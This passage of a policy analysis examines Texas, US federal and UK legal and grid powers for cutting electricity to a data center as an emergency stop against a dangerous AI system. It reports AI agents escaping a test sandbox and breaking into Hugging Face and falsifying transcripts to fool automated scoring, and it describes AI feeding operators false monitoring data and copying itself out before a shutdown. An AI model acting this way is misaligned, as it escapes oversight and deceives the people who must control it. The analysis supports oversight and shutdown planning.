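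| Governor's disaster powers | The governor | Probably both | Arguable | Arguable |
| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | The energy secretary | Grid operators, utilities and customers with generators | Arguable | Very weak |
| Federal Power Act, section 215A | The energy secretary, once the president has identified an emergency in writing | Owners, operators and users of critical grid equipment | Clear | Absent |

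### ERCOT's powers

The curtailment provisions in Senate Bill 6 apply when there is a problem on the grid, usually a shortage. Section 39.169, which covers data centers beside existing power plants, has the loosest wording, because its "certain events" need not be shortages. The PUCT could perhaps count a cyberattack from the site as one of these events. But the Texas Legislature allowed only conditions "necessary to maintain system reliability", which rules out the hospital case.

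City-owned utilities and cooperatives have more freedom because they can add their own requirements for large customers. A city could try to make each new data center agree that the utility may disconnect it on a named official's order. The data center's owner might argue that the term is unrelated to electric service, but would find that harder to argue after signing it.

ERCOT's operators probably don't need Senate Bill 6 to respond to an attack on the grid, because their general authority to protect reliability does not appear to depend on a shortage. If they knew that the attack came from a particular data center, they could instruct the utility to disconnect it, subject to the usual safety exception. Disconnecting it might take minutes, but tracing the attack could take far longer. In the hospital case, a disconnection would not help the grid, so a utility could reasonably refuse.

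### When a utility may act alone

A Texas utility can disconnect a customer without prior notice where "a known dangerous condition exists", for as long as the condition lasts. PUCT rule 25.29 applies to utilities that sell power directly to their customers. Rule 25.483 covers the competitive areas, where customers buy power from a retailer and the utility only delivers it. In those areas, either the retailer or the utility can authorize the disconnection.

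This may be the fastest power, because the utility needs no order from a regulator, a court or ERCOT. It is doubtful that it covers a dangerous AI system. The PUCT's rule also covers posting a notice at the premises, which suggests that its drafters were thinking of physical hazards such as damaged wiring or a flooded basement. A utility could argue that malicious commands to its own substations are also a dangerous condition. That argument would be much harder to make for an attack that doesn't affect the electricity supply, such as one on a hospital's computers.

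The standard delivery tariff, which sets the terms between utilities and customers in the competitive areas, gives a utility somewhat broader authority. It allows the utility to interrupt service in an emergency that threatens its own network or a connected one, which fits an attack on the grid well. It also allows interruptions that would reduce a possible danger to life or property. Read literally, that clause covers the hospital case, but it appears among provisions about inspecting and repairing the utility's equipment, and a court would probably interpret it in that context.

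A utility can also decline to use these powers, and it has little reason to agree. It would have to judge the behavior of software it has never seen, at the request of someone who cannot give the utility orders, and against the wishes of one of its largest customers.

### The governor's disaster powers

The Texas Disaster Act may be the only state law that applies in both cases. Its definition of a disaster covers widespread or severe damage, injury or loss of life or property from natural or human causes, and expressly includes a "cybersecurity event". The governor can declare a disaster without first asking the legislature if one has happened or is imminent. A declaration lasts up to 30 days unless the governor renews it, and the legislature can end it.

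During a disaster the governor's orders have the force of law. The governor can suspend many state regulations, control who occupies premises in the disaster area, and commandeer private property. None of these is a power to disconnect an electricity customer, but the governor's lawyers could argue that commandeering a substation includes operating its breakers, or that the state may take over the data center and switch it off. The owner could reply that the power to take and use property in a disaster does not include ordering one company to stop serving another.

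The harm could also occur in a different state from the data center. If the data center is in Texas and the affected hospitals are in Ohio, it is unclear whether Texas has a disaster.

A governor could issue such an order within hours, perhaps faster with a draft ready. The state could also ask a court to order the owner to stop the system. This would have a firmer legal basis but take longer, and the court's order would not itself cut the power.

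### Emergency orders from the Energy Department

The energy secretary can use section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act in wartime, or in an emergency caused by a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of electricity, fuel or equipment, "or other causes". An attack on the grid would qualify, but an attack on a hospital probably would not, because the rest of the list concerns electricity and a court would expect the "other causes" to concern it too.

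The law limits the orders the secretary can issue more tightly than the conditions for issuing them. The secretary can require temporary connections between facilities, and can require companies to generate, deliver, exchange or transmit electricity. These measures all supply or move power, so to justify a disconnection, the department would have to argue that control over deliveries includes the authority to stop them.

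The backup-generator orders of January 2026 are a step toward legal authority to cut power for a reason other than a shortage. They let ERCOT tell data centers to stop using grid power, but they did so by requiring the data centers to run their backup generators.

The section's main advantage is speed. The secretary can act without notice or a hearing, and ERCOT got its January order the same day it asked for one. In an April 2025 executive order, the president told the department to speed up its process, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act*. That instruction applies when a grid operator forecasts that it must interrupt supply to prevent a complete grid failure, so it would not cover an AI emergency on a grid that is working normally. The department can also keep renewing its orders, and one series ran from June 2017 to March 2019.

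### Grid security emergencies

Congress added section 215A to the Federal Power Act in 2015, and it is the clearest authority for disconnecting a data center that is attacking the grid. As set out in the U.S. Code, a "grid security emergency" caused by a cyberattack has two elements:

- **The act:** someone commits a malicious act, using electronic communication, that could disrupt devices or networks essential to the reliability of critical grid equipment.
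- **The effect:** the act disrupts those devices or networks, with significant adverse effects on reliability.

Imminent danger of both is enough, so the government does not have to wait for a blackout. The definition also covers electromagnetic pulses, solar storms and physical attacks.

Congress probably did not consider in 2015 whether an attack by an AI system could be "malicious". If a person directs the system to attack the grid, the person's malice is enough. If the system attacks without such direction, the owner could argue that software can't be malicious and that its developer meant no harm. A president facing a real attack would be unlikely to accept that argument, and a court would probably be slow to overrule the president while the attack continued.

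The president must first identify the emergency in writing. The energy secretary can then order whatever measures the secretary judges necessary to protect or restore the reliability of the equipment, "with or without notice, hearing, or report". The secretary must consult FERC, grid companies and the Canadian and Mexican authorities, but only as far as the urgency allows. An order expires after 15 days. The secretary can reissue it for up to 15 more days, but needs a new written determination from the president each time.

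The Energy Department wrote a procedural rule for these orders (Federal Register, 2018). Under the rule, an emergency counts as declared once the president has issued the determination and given it to the energy secretary (eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations). The paperwork could therefore be very quick, and most of the time would be spent establishing what is happening and persuading the president of it.

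An order can apply to any "owner, user, or operator" of critical electric infrastructure. This scope is unusually wide for electricity law, since it may include the data center as well as the utility. A data center could deny that it is a "user" of critical infrastructure if no one else depends on the line that serves it, but the secretary could still have it disconnected by giving the order to the utility. The section probably covers Texas too, because it protects assets of the bulk-power system, the network to which NERC's reliability standards apply.

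None of this helps in the hospital case, because an order must protect the reliability of the grid, however serious the harm elsewhere. If officials had evidence that the same system was about to attack the grid, they could argue that the danger was imminent, but a general suspicion would not be enough.

Section 215A could also work against an emergency stop. It requires the secretary to designate facilities that are critical to national defense and depend on outside electricity, and lets the secretary issue emergency orders to protect the equipment that supplies them. If a data center ran AI systems for the military, the government might designate it and then use the section to keep its power on.

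### Who pays for a wrongful cut

Disconnecting a 1 GW AI data center by mistake would cost about $14 million a day, assuming, as earlier, that its computing is worth $5 billion a year. Over the 15 days of a single federal order, the cost would be about $205 million.

The company that opens the breaker carries more legal risk than the organization that orders it to. The Texas Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that ERCOT has sovereign immunity, which protects it from most claims for damages. Investor-owned utilities don't have that immunity. The standard delivery tariff protects them from most claims over interruptions, including claims for lost profits, but does not rule out damages for gross negligence or intentional misconduct. Because opening a breaker is always intentional, the question would be whether it was misconduct. The data center's owner would struggle to show that if the utility had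 a valid instruction from ERCOT, but would have a better case if the utility relied on its own reading of "dangerous condition".

A federal order gives a utility limited legal protection. Under section 215A, an action necessary to obey the order does not count as a violation of the Federal Power Act or a reliability standard. The section also treats compliance with the order as compliance with a section 202(c) order, which brings protection under environmental law. Neither provision expressly bars a customer from suing for breach of contract. The utility would have a strong argument that a binding federal order excuses the breach, but it might have to make that argument in court. The protection also does not require a court to dismiss claims over grossly negligent conduct.

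Under the text that the U.S. Congress (2015) enacted, a utility or other company is protected from environmental liability for what it did to comply with a section 202(c) order while the order stood, even if a court later sets the order aside. This could matter to a data center that ran its diesel generators because of such an order.

A disconnected data center's right to compensation is uncertain. Under section 215A, FERC must set up a way for owners, operators and users to recover substantial costs of complying, if they incurred those costs prudently and can't recover them through rates or market prices. A data center could claim as a user. Extra fuel and staff time seem to be costs of complying, but lost AI revenue is less clearly one. Under section 202(c), the parties can agree on compensation, and if they don't, the government can set it. The Texas Disaster Act provides compensation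 for commandeered property, but an owner might not qualify if the state only interrupted its power supply.

### American proposals

Members of Congress have made three major proposals that would let the federal government block dangerous AI models, but none was law in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department.

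The powers reported by Transformer cover AI models and their developers, not electricity. Schiff's bill would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would station government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of their models' unintended actions. A regulator with these powers could tell a company to withdraw a model, which would provide the legal basis missing in the hospital case. If the company didn't comply, the regulator would still need someone with the authority to cut the power.

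### Britain's "last-resort" clause

Britain has considered a law that would let a minister order a data center to shut down. The proposal was an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services and their suppliers. Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, drafted the first version (Sobel, *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, 2026). His supporters included Conservatives and a member of Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party. The House of Commons took up the amendment for debate on June 16, along with many others (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026).

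Three members of the House of Lords then proposed a revised version, which appears in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). Under it, regulations could give the secretary of state power to order the shutdown of data centers or widely used AI systems. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that important computer networks had been compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that it posed a catastrophic risk. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days.

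Both cases above could qualify if the harm were large enough, since the clause covers essential services and human life as well as infrastructure. It would not cover, for example, an AI system that helped someone design a pathogen without compromising any network.

The clause would also require preparation, which the American emergency powers mostly do not. Data center operators and AI providers would have to install the equipment needed to carry out a shutdown, give the minister a secure communication channel, and hold regular exercises. After a shutdown, they could not resume operations until they had reported on the incident and taken steps to prevent another. Breaking these requirements could bring up to two years in prison. The clause does not expressly make it an offense to disobey the shutdown direction, though the regulations could add a duty to obey.

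The proposal does not mention electricity. If the minister believed that an operator was breaking the requirements, or was about to, the regulations could let the minister or a designated person close premises, turn off systems or take "any other action necessary to control the risk". A minister could perhaps designate an electricity network company and have it cut the power. The operator subject to the action could then ask the High Court for relief, including compensation. This part is confusing in the Lords version, which adds a paragraph on penalties without renumbering the cross-references that follow.

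The government opposed the idea, arguing that blocking a dangerous model inside Britain would do little if the model remained available elsewhere, according to a BBC report in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). Monitor's *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, found the decision understandable. He did not think a single country's switch was feasible without the cooperation of AI providers and the whole infrastructure. Sobel also introduced a separate bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI. Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the government would not support that bill either.

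On October 19 the government proposed a milder amendment, intended to help it learn how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in a critical opinion piece titled *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes the amendment as granting broad discretion to inspect AI companies and have their models tested, with sanctions for companies that refuse.

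The bill's existing national security powers may matter more for electricity. Ministers could direct regulated companies to act against a threat to national security if the action is necessary and proportionate, according to a memorandum from UK Parliament. In February an opposition member proposed adding an explicit power to make companies disable hardware or software (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 43*, 2026), which suggests some doubt that the original wording went that far. The bill's rules cover data center operators, and the regulations it amends also cover the energy sector. A minister could therefore conceivably direct an electricity network company to cut off a data center, although nobody seems to have drafted the power for that purpose.

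The bill was close to becoming law in early December. The Commons considered the Lords' changes on November 24, and the Lords were due to return to the bill on December 7, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

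## Using a grid disconnection to stop a dangerous AI system

Since at least 2023, people have proposed cutting the power to data centers as an AI emergency stop. Supporters mostly treat it as a last resort. Critics doubt that officials could act fast enough, or that a power cut would shut down every copy of a dangerous system.

### The proposals

Elon Musk suggested in a 2023 interview with Tucker Carlson that the government should have a contingency plan for shutting off power to AI server centers. "You can just cut the power," he said, according to a transcript in The Daily Wire. When Carlson asked what would trigger the cut, Musk gave the example of administrator passwords that stop working, then admitted he had no precise answer.

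The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from advanced AI, published *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025). Barnett, Scher and Abecassis point out that authorities would first have to find the hardware running the system. They call shutting it down "relatively technically straightforward" if it is only in data centers. If it has spread to personal computers, they are unsure that anyone could shut it down, and they suggest research into shutting down parts of the electrical grid, which would black out a whole area instead of disconnecting one customer.

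Scher and Thiergart describe a cooperative form of disconnection in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). A data center's operator could unplug it from both its primary and its backup power supply to prove that its chips are not training a large model. Inspectors could check the disconnection using the site's power draw, what they know about its generators, and perhaps thermal imaging. A grid operator, by contrast, can cut off only the primary supply.

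American politicians took up the broader idea of a "kill switch" after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23. It would let the federal government quickly order companies to turn off AI tools that may threaten the public, according to *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), an article posted by Lieu's office. The German broadcaster DW objected that the government would still depend on the cooperation of profit-driven companies. A power cut appeals to some people because it might work without the companies' cooperation.

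### The doubts

The closest study of the question is a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, call a grid disconnection "at best a weak backstop". They put it last in a series of six responses because it is the least precise and the most costly:

1. The developer, or the company using the system, monitors it and notices the problem.
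2. The developer or cloud provider disconnects the system from the network and revokes its credentials.
3. The developer shuts down the model.
4. The data center's operator shuts down the building.
5. Authorities force internet companies to cut the site's network links.
6. The utility, grid operator or government cuts the site's grid supply.

The last step matters only if the earlier ones fail. In the paper's example, a mid-sized firm adapts a licensed AI model for commercial cyber operations and runs it as an agent in a rented part of a data center. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospitals, and produces false logs so that the firm's monitoring shows nothing. The model's developer cannot control this version, and nobody has a complete list of the agent's credentials.

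Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and lawfully cut the power in such a case. That seems right for an attack on hospitals but is probably too strong for an attack on the grid. The federal authority over grid security emergencies could apply there once the president had identified such an emergency in writing. The intrusions into utilities in their example might qualify if they endangered the grid's reliability.

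A court could order a disconnection, but Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) notes that an AI agent might copy itself elsewhere before the order took effect. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) notes that companies can turn off individual servers, but powerful AI systems run across many of them.

RAND, a research organization that often works for the US government, has studied more drastic measures. In a November 2025 paper, Vermeer examined three ways to counter a rogue AI that had already spread around the world: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown, and specialized AI tools to fight it. He deliberately left out more local options, which would include disconnecting a data center.

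Detailed research on using grid operators' own tools to stop a dangerous AI system appears to be rare. Most of this work treats a power cut as a single action and does not specify who would open which breaker or what would still be running afterwards.

### What an emergency stop needs

A grid operator's tool would have to meet seven requirements to work as an AI emergency stop:

- **Lawful authority:** someone has a clear right to order the cut because of what the AI system is doing.
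- **Speed:** the cut happens within minutes of the order.
- **Reach:** the tool works at most of the sites where a dangerous system might run.
- **Completeness:** every computer at the site stops, including those with batteries, generators or an on-site power plant.
- **Selectivity:** the cut affects little besides the dangerous system.
- **Resistance:** the cut works even if the AI system or the site's owner tries to prevent it.
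- **Safe reversal:** power can return without upsetting the grid or restarting the dangerous system.

The ratings below are rough judgments. Nearly every tool has a legal basis, but for a purpose other than stopping a dangerous AI system, so the second column gives the trigger for each tool instead of a rating.

| Tool | Legal trigger | Speed | Reach | Completeness | Selectivity | Resistance | Reversal |
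|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm load shed in Texas; PJM's manual load dump | Power shortage | Fair | Good | Poor | Poor | Fair | Fair |
| Section 39.170(a) protocol | Firm load shed | Fair | Fair | Poor | Fair | Poor | Good |
| Section 37.0561(e), "deploy" or "curtail" | Market services used up | Fair | Poor | Poor | Fair | Poor | Good |
| Section 39.169 conditions, as at Goodnight | Grid emergency | Fair | Poor | Poor | Fair | Fair | Good |
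| Paid emergency and reserve programs | Shortage or falling frequency | Fair | Poor | Poor | Fair | Poor | Good |
| Voluntary early curtailment | Low reserves | Fair | Poor | Poor | Fair | Fair | Good |
| ERCOT's dispatch of controllable loads | Prices and grid limits | Good | Poor | Poor | Fair | Poor | Good |
| Automatic under-frequency relays | Low frequency only | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor | Good | Fair |
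| Conditional connections in SPP, PJM and Ireland | Grid constraint or shortage | Fair | Poor | Poor | Fair | Fair | Good |
| Federal backup-generator orders | Electricity emergency | Fair | Fair | Poor | Fair | Poor | Good |
| Breaker between the site and the grid | Threat to the grid; otherwise arguable at best | Good | Fair | Depends on backup | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Breaker between the computers and both the grid and an on-site plant | Threat to the grid; otherwise arguable at best | Good | Poor | Depends on backup, but better | Fair | Fair | Fair |

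The relays get a poor rating for speed because nobody can trigger them on demand.

Adding up the ratings would be misleading because a single failure can prevent the stop from working. The two breakers rate best. Most of the other tools are easy to reverse because the owner lowers the load gradually, but the owner can also refuse to lower it.

An owner that shut down its own computers would do so faster, more completely and more selectively than any tool in the table could. A grid disconnection is therefore worth considering mainly when the owner can't or won't act.

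### A 1,000 MW campus in Texas

The following example uses an imaginary campus and these assumptions:

- The campus connected in the spring of 2026, before the governor's August pause, which could delay 49.8 GW of projects, according to Patel (2026), in *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*.
- It uses 1,000 MW, of which 600 MW comes from the grid and 400 MW from gas turbines on site. The turbines can also send power to the grid.
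- Of the 600 MW of computing that relies on the grid, 200 MW has batteries and diesel generators with a day's fuel. The other 400 MW has no backup.
- If the grid supply fails, the campus's controls drop everything the turbines can't carry within a fraction of a second, so the turbines keep running their 400 MW of computing. Those halls have no other backup.
- The AI system can run in any hall.
- The system is attacking the grid, and ERCOT knows which campus it is in.

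The last assumption leaves out tracing an attack to one campus, which could take hours or days and might be the longest step. Suppose the utility opens the breakers ten minutes after ERCOT's operators decide to act.

If the grid suddenly lost 600 MW of demand and responded as strongly as it did to the 2022 Odessa event, frequency would rise by about 0.09 Hz. That is not dangerous, so ERCOT would not need to disconnect the load in stages.

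The table shows how much computing keeps running, counted from the moment the breakers open.

| Computing halls | Before | After 1 minute | After 30 minutes | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines | 400 MW | 400 MW | 400 MW | 400 MW |
| Grid, with diesel backup | 200 MW | 200 MW, on batteries or generators | 200 MW, on generators | 0–200 MW, depending on fuel |
| Grid, no backup | 400 MW | 0 MW | 0 MW | 0 MW |
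| **Total** | **1,000 MW** | **600 MW** | **600 MW** | **400–600 MW** |

The disconnection stops 40% of the computing at once and perhaps another 20% a day later. The turbines keep the rest running for as long as the pipeline supplies gas. At the computing power per megawatt that Epoch AI estimates for Microsoft's Atlanta site, 400 MW would power the equivalent of about 466,000 H100 chips.

The diesel generators would burn about 336,000 gallons a day, or 42 tanker loads. Deliveries on that scale would be difficult but may be possible. Gottlieb's *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES* cites Virginia's environmental regulator on data centers that ran on backup power for several days after an outage.

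If the company that represents the campus in ERCOT's market instead has the load's own breaker opened, the computers lose power from both the grid and the turbines, which keep supplying the grid. Only the 200 MW of load with diesel backup keeps running past the first minute, and it too may stop after a day. The cut removes 1,000 MW of demand and raises grid frequency by about 0.15 Hz, which the grid should still withstand.

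This second breaker stops twice as much computing at first, but the company that receives the order may work for the campus's owner. And if the turbines had no connection to the grid, as Crusoe plans at Goodnight, ERCOT's rules would not require a breaker there. To stop the last 200 MW, someone would have to turn off the generators on site or keep fuel trucks away for a day or more, and the grid operator has no tools to do either.

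If the controls reacted too slowly, the load on 400 MW of turbines would briefly far exceed their capacity, and they would probably trip. The campus's power would then fall to about 200 MW, at least until staff restarted the turbines.

In every version, the AI model remains on the campus's storage drives. When power returns, the servers could restart it from the last saved copy, so someone would have to secure those drives before the utility reconnected the campus.

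### The same campus, connected in 2023

Opening the breaker at an identically equipped campus that connected in 2023 would also stop its computers. That campus should have a remotely operated breaker, because ERCOT's interim rules had required one since March 2022.

ERCOT and the utility would be less prepared. Section 39.170(a) would not require the utility to have a curtailment protocol for the site, and Senate Bill 6 would require the owner to disclose the backup generators only if the campus had expanded. ERCOT might open the breaker without knowing that 600 MW of computing would keep running.

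A campus of that age might instead have been built as an ordinary cloud data center, with diesel backup for everything and no turbines. All 1,000 MW would then still be running after 30 minutes, but the generators would burn about 1.7 million gallons of diesel a day, and replacing it would take 210 tanker loads. Such a campus would probably lose most of its computing after a day or two, while the 2026 campus could keep 400 MW running indefinitely.

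### Copies running elsewhere

The most serious objection is that the dangerous system may already be running elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues concede that cutting the power is unlikely to work if an agent can re-establish itself in another location faster than authorities can detect it and order a shutdown.

Running an AI model also takes far less computing than training it. Suppose one copy of a frontier model needs 64 chips. At the density of Microsoft's Atlanta site, those chips would draw about 55 kilowatts. ERCOT's breaker rule applies only to sites of 75 MW or more, so a site just below that size could run more than 1,300 copies without being covered. Many smaller buildings could each run a few dozen copies, and a utility might have no remote switch for any of those buildings.

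Copying may also be fast. If a model takes up two terabytes and the system can send data out at 10 gigabits a second, one copy takes about 27 minutes. ERCOT must give the Goodnight data center 60 minutes' notice when practicable, which would be enough time for the system to escape. The first half hour on backup power would also be enough if the network equipment stayed on.

This suggests that authorities should cut the site's network links before its power, or at the same moment. It also suggests that they should give no warning, because a warning could give a hostile AI system time to prepare. Grid operators warn customers so that they can prepare, and Texas rules require utilities to give customers as much notice as practicable.

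A power cut could still be useful after some copies of a system had escaped. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) treats a system as contained if it can no longer operate freely, even if it survives. Losing several large campuses would leave the system with fewer running copies and less computing power to improve itself. That would give responders more time against a system that depends on large amounts of computing power, but would help much less against one that can do serious damage from a few dozen machines.

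### Hospitals and other users

Disconnecting a data center can also harm people who have nothing to do with the dangerous system. In the example from Brown University, the agent rents space in a building that other companies also use, and the utility could only cut power to the whole building.

AI systems are also becoming harder to do without. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) describes AI as rapidly becoming integral to America's critical infrastructure. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) warns that interruptions inside data centers can put vital national functions at risk. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper, argues that once AI runs power grids, communications and finance, shutting it down might do enough damage to disrupt civilization.

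Scher and Thiergart propose keeping important non-AI computing out of AI data centers. That would help a lot, but owners have no obligation to do it, and it wouldn't protect people who depend on the AI system itself. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) advises organizations to plan for a shutdown. For a hospital, that could mean having staff who can work without the software.

Companies usually buy backup power for the services whose customers can least tolerate an outage, so those services would probably keep running after a grid disconnection. But a dangerous AI system in the same data halls would keep running too, and shutting off the generators to stop it would also cut off services such as hospital records.

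Some tools are more precise than a grid disconnection. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes options ranging from blocking one internet address or disconnecting one chip to cutting off a whole data center. It advises officials to look for the least disruptive option that would halt the incident. Opening the breaker at a substation would rarely be the least disruptive option if the data center's owner was cooperating.

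### False alarms

Stopping a 1 GW campus for a day would cost its owner about $14 million, by the earlier estimate. If the stop would prevent $1 billion of damage, it would be worth ordering even with only a 1.4% chance that the alarm was real and the cut would work. On these figures, officials should accept many false alarms.

The calculation leaves out harm to other users, which could be much larger than the owner's loss. It also leaves out the effect on later decisions, since a utility that has disconnected a customer needlessly may hesitate the next time.

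Officials would also need to know which data center to disconnect, because cutting off the wrong one would do harm and leave an attack running. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that working out who was responsible emerged as a key need in an exercise where participants acted as the president's senior security advisers during a simulated global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

An AI system could make this harder by deceiving the people who have to decide. Colgan and colleagues warn that a capable system might feed its operators false monitoring data so that nobody realizes anything is wrong. It could presumably also make an uninvolved site look like the source of the danger. One safeguard is to prepare evidence that the system can't easily alter, such as network records kept by another company. Musk had no precise answer, but officials could agree on thresholds in advance.

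### Attacks on the switch

A remote switch that can stop a data center is a tempting target. Researchers who proposed kill switches for AI hardware gave this warning in 2024, according to a summary on Slashdot. The headline of a 2026 Washington Examiner opinion piece makes a much stronger claim: *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it*.

Part of this risk already exists for grid disconnections. Texas utilities can open large customers' breakers remotely, and they have to protect that equipment whether or not anyone uses it to stop an AI system. Using the breakers for that purpose as well doesn't make them easier to attack.

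The risk would grow if the government built one central switch for many sites. An attacker who cut off 10,000 MW at once could black out much of Texas. A safer design would leave the switches with separate utilities and limit how much load any one command could drop. It could also require two people to approve a command and confirm it through a separate channel.

Those precautions make a legitimate stop slower and easier to obstruct. In the RAND exercise, the AI controlled physical systems, including the controls for water and power supplies, according to the full report. If an AI system had compromised the utility's control room or its communications, the remote command might never reach the breaker.

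The best fallback is probably to have a trained person go to the substation and open the breaker by hand. This takes longer, and the person needs a way in that doesn't depend on the site's owner, but it would work without the network that the AI system might have compromised.

Rosenfeld (2026), in *Proposal for an Automatic AI Circuit Breaker System*, suggests fitting data centers with simple mechanical breakers that trip automatically and have no internet connection. These would be hard to hack, but if a false signal tripped them at many data centers at once, they could cause the sudden loss of demand that grid operators are trying to prevent.

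### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A power cut would not have been quicker or more precise than what OpenAI did, because the main delay was in recognizing the danger.

OpenAI was running the agents in closed test environments to measure their hacking skills. According to OpenAI's technical report, a security tool raised an alert on June 27 after agents began probing its internal network. The staff on call traced this to the test and advised that the run did not need to stop. On July 5, a second alert led the staff to discover that agents had taken control of an internal service that supplied software packages. The staff took the service offline the same day and revoked the agents' credentials.

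The tests resumed on July 7. Within days, agents found another flaw in the same service and used it to reach the internet. They compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. OpenAI noticed suspicious internal activity on July 19, connected it to the break-in the next day and took its first containment measures.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. By the morning of July 12, many of their runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators the investigators identified, and the attack was dying down, though nobody had stopped it. OpenAI noticed something on July 19, six days after the break-in ended, so cutting the power then would have been too late to stop it.

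A power cut on July 11 could have interrupted the attack, but nobody at OpenAI knew the attack was happening. Before anyone could cut the right power supply, Hugging Face would have had to trace the intrusion to OpenAI, and OpenAI or the authorities would then have had to find the right data center. Blocking the stolen credentials would probably have been faster.

Cutting the power would also have been much less precise. On July 5, OpenAI disabled one service and the credentials that agents were using. Disconnecting the building would have stopped every other job there that lacked backup power, and any code that the agents had left on Hugging Face's servers could have kept running.

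The incident gives some support for a stop that doesn't rely on software. Wijk and colleagues evaluated transcripts and found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of them. The falsifications were small, and where agents explained their reasoning, they were trying to fool the test's automated scoring, not people. If the agents had used the same skills to hide from OpenAI's staff or lock them out, a physical switch would have been more valuable.

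But OpenAI's staff could have stopped the test on June 27, and they judged that they did not need to. Someone who controlled the building's power would have faced the same decision with the same information.
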